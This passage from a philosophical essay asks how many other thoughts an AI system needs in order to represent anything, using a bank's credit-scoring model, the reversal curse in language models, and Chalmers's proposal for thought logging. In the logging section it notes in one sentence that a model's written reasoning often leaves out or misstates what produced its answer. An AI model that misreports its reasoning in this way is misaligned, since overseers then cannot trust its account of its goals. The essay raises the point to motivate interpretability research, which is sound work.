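Suppose the researcher shows that the model uses the direction to represent latitude. A latitude of 52 degrees is true or false only once the model attributes it to a place, such as Warsaw, so the model also needs some way to pick out the city. It may need much more, such as an idea of north, and the extent question is how much more it needs.

Cappelen and Dever ask whether SmartCredit, if it represents that Lucie is high risk, must also understand credit, money and borrowing, or whether it could have that one thought and no others. The answer depends on what a single complete thought requires. They divide the thought into three parts: referring to Lucie, denoting the property of being high risk, and *predicating* the property of her, which means attributing it to her. On their account, training anchors the property, so the reference to Lucie and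 the predication still need explaining.

### Referring to Lucie

SmartCredit might not use the name "Lucie". It receives a long list of details, C, and works out whether someone with all those details is a high risk. On the simplest reading, its output means "something satisfying C is high risk", and the bank adds the assumption that Lucie satisfies C. But if one entry is wrong, perhaps a credit card that belongs to somebody else, then C doesn't fit Lucie and probably fits nobody. The bank can't easily check whether C fits Lucie, because C may contain 100,000 numbers.

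Cappelen and Dever therefore turn to *mental files*. A mental file is a cluster of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. On François Recanati's version, which they mostly follow, a file refers to whatever the thinker gains information from through a suitable relation, such as seeing it or hearing about it. Your file on a neighbour would still be about the neighbour even if everything in it were false.

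To work out which object a file refers to, they use Gareth Evans's idea of a *dominant source*. Evans imagined a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers take him for the youth and call him Turnip. At first, most of what they associate with the name comes from the youth, so they are saying false things about the youth. As they see more of the stranger, he becomes the dominant source, and the name comes to refer to him. Dominance depends on both the amount of information from a source and the weight of that information.

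If C is SmartCredit's file, it is about Lucie as long as she is its dominant source, even if the file includes the wrong credit card. If the bank kept adding another customer's records, the score would eventually be about that customer. Cappelen and Dever think that dominance depends partly on what interpreters care about, so there may be no exact point at which this happens.

This account needs some repair. Its principle is about information that a system receives in training, but Lucie's details arrive only when she applies. Files are also supposed to last, but if Lucie applies again next year, SmartCredit will process a new list, and nothing will connect it with the old one unless someone has given the system a memory. A person, by contrast, can realise that two files are about the same woman and merge them. SmartCredit's reference to Lucie therefore seems more like pointing at a stranger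 than using a name.

### Attributing the risk to her

Listing Lucie and high risk makes no claim about anyone. Cappelen and Dever explain what is missing by drawing on the philosophers Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, who treat predication as an act. Hanks takes it to be the act of sorting things into groups. His example is a wasp trained to find landmines by smell. When the wasp flies to an object, it predicates smelling like TNT of that object.

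Cappelen and Dever also hypothesise that an act counts as predication because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. In SmartCredit's case, the output's function would be to get the bank to treat the applicant as risky. They leave open whether the function comes from the designers' intentions, from whatever helps the system to survive, or from the goals of people and machine together.

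They have now used Kripke for the property, Evans for the person and functions for predication, although many philosophers treat these theories as competitors. They defend this partly by saying that they endorse none of the three and only want to show that each can be adapted to AI. Their better reason is that predication isn't something anyone could point at or track, whereas Lucie can be the source of a file and risky borrowers can turn up in the training data. Predication is more like the word "and", whose meaning lies in what it does to the phrases it joins.

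The hypothesis has a gap, because it explains predication in terms of judgement. If a loan officer makes the judgement, Alfred can say that she does the predicating and SmartCredit merely prompts her. But in the original story no human takes part, and other software refuses the loan. The function of SmartCredit's output is then just to cause a refusal, much as the function of a cistern's float is to cause a valve to shut. We would still need a standard for representing to distinguish the output from the float.

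### Recombining the parts

Evans also proposed a demanding condition on thought, the *generality constraint*, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *b* is F, for any *b* they can think about, and that *a* is G, for any property G they have a conception of. If I can think that Lucie is tall and that Ben is rich, I can also think that Lucie is rich and that Ben is tall. Someone who can think about *m* objects and *n* properties can therefore think *mn* simple thoughts.

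The constraint exists because a thought about Lucie is supposed to have a part that is about her. If someone could think "Lucie is tall" but could think nothing else about Lucie and could not think that anyone else was tall, we would have little reason to divide that thought into a part for Lucie and a part for being tall.

SmartCredit does surprisingly well on this test. It can classify Ben as high risk as easily as Lucie. It can't represent Lucie as patient, but the test only covers properties that the thinker has a conception of. SmartCredit may have a conception of only one property, in which case it passes by default the half of the test that requires applying different properties to the same person.

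The test becomes harder if the network's hidden states represent other properties, such as owning a home. A researcher could then check whether the same state plays the same role for Lucie as for Ben. If home ownership corresponded to one direction for London applicants and an unrelated direction for Leeds applicants, she would have found two narrower representations rather than a single general one.

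### Credit, money and borrowing

*Holism* is a stricter view, on which a thought has its content partly because of its links with other thoughts. In a well-known example from Stephen Stich (1983), Mrs T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory, could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It seems wrong to say that she still believed McKinley was assassinated. The case for SmartCredit is weaker than the case for Mrs T, because SmartCredit never had the surrounding beliefs. It can't even take in a question about what happens when a borrower doesn't repay.

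Holists have trouble saying which of a representation's links to other representations affect its meaning. If every link counts, the same score would have different meanings in two copies of SmartCredit that learned from different years' records, and Lucie and her bank could hardly mean the same thing by "loan". A moderate holist can say that only some links count. For example, a link with repayment seems essential to credit risk, while a link with liking French films does not. But the holist then needs a principle for deciding which links count, and SmartCredit may rely heavily on a link that seems inessential, such as the one with French films.

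At the permissive extreme, Jerry Fodor held that a basic concept gets its content from its own causal connection with things in the world, so a creature could in principle have one such concept and no others. Chalmers is nearly as permissive in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, although these may not be beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. On such a view, SmartCredit could represent risk even if nothing in the network represented money, because training connected its scores with the labels on past borrowers.

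Even here, "only one thought" is an exaggeration. SmartCredit's output answers only one question about each applicant, but it can be any number from 1 to 1,000. The bank learns something from a score of 550 only because the network could have produced 700 instead.

Externalism allows people to refer to things they know little about, which seems to support the permissive side. In an example from Tyler Burge, a patient thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis, because he uses the word as part of a community in which doctors settle what it means. The example shows that a thinker can be ignorant or mistaken about a subject. It doesn't show that he can get by with no other thoughts about it, since the patient also believes that arthritis is painful and that doctors treat it.

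SmartCredit doesn't defer to anyone, either. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an expert who is always easy to consult might count as part of a person's own mind. We could similarly treat SmartCredit and the bank's staff as one system. That system would certainly represent money and borrowing, but nobody doubted that the staff could do so, and this wouldn't show that SmartCredit can.

### Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

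Unlike SmartCredit, language models deal with a great many subjects, so the doubt is whether their apparent thoughts connect in the way a thinker's should. Some of the best-known evidence is the *reversal curse*, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't produce "B is A".

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and then to name the child of each parent it had identified. As Cappelen and Dever (2025) report in *Going Whole Hog*, it succeeded 79% of the time on questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of the time on questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" People write about Tom Cruise far more than about his mother, so this gap could just reflect what was in the training text. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne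 composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name.

Edited facts behave in a similar way. In work that Chalmers describes, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests the change reached some related ideas. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

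These failures count against the view that the model stores a fact once, in a form that any later question can use. They are weaker evidence that models fail the generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be *able* to have the recombined thought but doesn't require them to recall it on request. When "A is B" is in the prompt, models can usually work out the reverse, so they seem able to recombine the parts in that case.

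Cappelen and Dever reply that people may have the same trouble. A film fan has a mental file on Tom Cruise with his mother's name in it, but no file on Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so her name doesn't remind the fan that she is his mother. This is a fair answer to the celebrity result, but it is less convincing for the invented composers, because someone who had just memorised thirty such facts would surely do better than chance when asked about them in reverse.

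Research from 2025 suggests that the reversal curse depends heavily on how models learn. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models handled reversals much better when the facts were in the prompt than after training on them, and that adding inferences from those facts to the training data narrowed the gap. Shen Nie and colleagues built LLaDA, a language model that learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It could recall the previous line of a Chinese poem almost as well as the following line, whereas GPT-4o did much worse backwards than forwards. So the curse isn't a limit on neural networks in general, and GPT-4's 33% doesn't show how current models perform.

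The wider disagreement continues. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) write that some people credit the models with human-like capacities while others see shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to older disagreements about what language and cognition are.

### From one answer to a whole mind

If thoughts come in networks, then one thought is evidence of many others. Cappelen and Dever build their later book, *Going Whole Hog*, on this idea. They start from the observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They argue that anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, which requires intentions, which in turn require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.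 *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the book as unusual in defending so much at once, though the book takes no position on consciousness.

Cappelen and Dever mean the links in this chain as evidence, not as a claim that knowledge consists in answering questions. They allow that a creature with a single isolated mental state may be possible, but think we are unlikely ever to meet one. Yet if their earlier book is right about SmartCredit, Lucie's bank may already be running one. Either SmartCredit has no thoughts, or a system can have thoughts with far fewer other mental states than the later argument leads us to expect.

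They consider a critic, Adam, who accepts that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They object that this makes the correct answer a fluke and leaves Adam with no reason to rely on Claude's next answer. I think Adam can reply that the bank relies on SmartCredit's next score because of the system's training and record, without supposing that it knows anything about loans, and that he could rely on Claude in the same way.

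Cappelen and Dever's case for the opening observation is also open to question. They argue that people are excellent at detecting minds, and would put the success rate well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a person for a mindless object or a refrigerator for a thinker. These are easy cases, and a test that handles them almost perfectly may still be poor at classifying something that talks like a person but works like neither a person nor a refrigerator. Cappelen and Dever answer that we don't rely on human appearance, because we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But in fiction the author has usually decided that the creature has a mind.

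Goldstein and Levinstein, who leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, stop at an earlier point in the chain.

### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers would look for the rest of the network inside the machine. He argues that finding a system's concepts is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is complete, the system may believe it, want it to be true, or only suppose it. He therefore proposes *thought logging*, a program that would list a system's attitudes over time. Part of a chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

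Existing methods provide parts of this. In work by Feng and colleagues that Chalmers discusses, one probe finds the people mentioned in a text and another finds the countries. A third, the *binding probe*, matches people to countries using a part of the network's activity where items that belong together have similar values. From a story about several people, the probes can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This is the closest thing so far to finding predication inside a network, although it covers only a few fixed kinds of fact.

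Researchers can also use the method to test the generality constraint. They could swap the binding values, so that Greg goes with France and somebody else with Italy, and see whether the model's answers change to match. If they do, the network has separate parts for people and places and can combine them in new ways.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever argue that studying a model's mechanisms can't help us discover its mental states. Human brains are black boxes too, and we find out what people think by talking to them and watching what they do. That works well for people, but Chalmers has a practical reason to want to study a model's mechanisms as well. A model's written reasoning often leaves out or misstates what led to its answer, so its conversation may be a poor guide to its goals.

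Chalmers acknowledges that no log could be complete. Anyone who believes *p* is arguably disposed to believe "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the list would never end. He suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, but inactive attitudes also matter for the extent question. A person still believes that Paris is in France while asleep, and a network can likewise store information in its weights that doesn't appear in its current activity. So a researcher who finds one active state can't conclude that the system has only one attitude.

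### A state without companions

On a demanding view, the extent question has to come first. If a state can have content only when the system also represents other things, a lone "550" doesn't represent anything, and there is no point in asking whether it means that Lucie will default or that she resembles people who did. The researcher with the dog unit would have to look at the rest of the network before she could tell her colleague whether the unit represents anything or what it represents.

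For a holist, a system's other representations also help determine *which* content a state has. Suppose the dog unit also responds to wolves. If the network has another unit for wolves, and later layers use it to override the dog unit, the dog unit's response to a wolf looks like a mistake that the network corrects. If nothing in the network separates wolves from dogs, "dog or wolf" is a better description of what the unit represents. On the permissive view, the wolf unit is only evidence about how the network uses the dog unit, which could have had its content without the wolf unit.

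Evans's view allows for a position between these. He intended the generality constraint for thoughts, which are made up of concepts, and he allowed that perception can represent the world without concepts. A honeybee's dance may likewise mean that there is nectar 400 metres away even though the bee can't think about nectar in general. By this standard, SmartCredit may fail to *think* that Lucie is high risk and still represent her as likely to default. That would be enough for her to complain that the score misrepresented her. To complain that SmartCredit believes she is careless with money, she would need evidence that it represents money.
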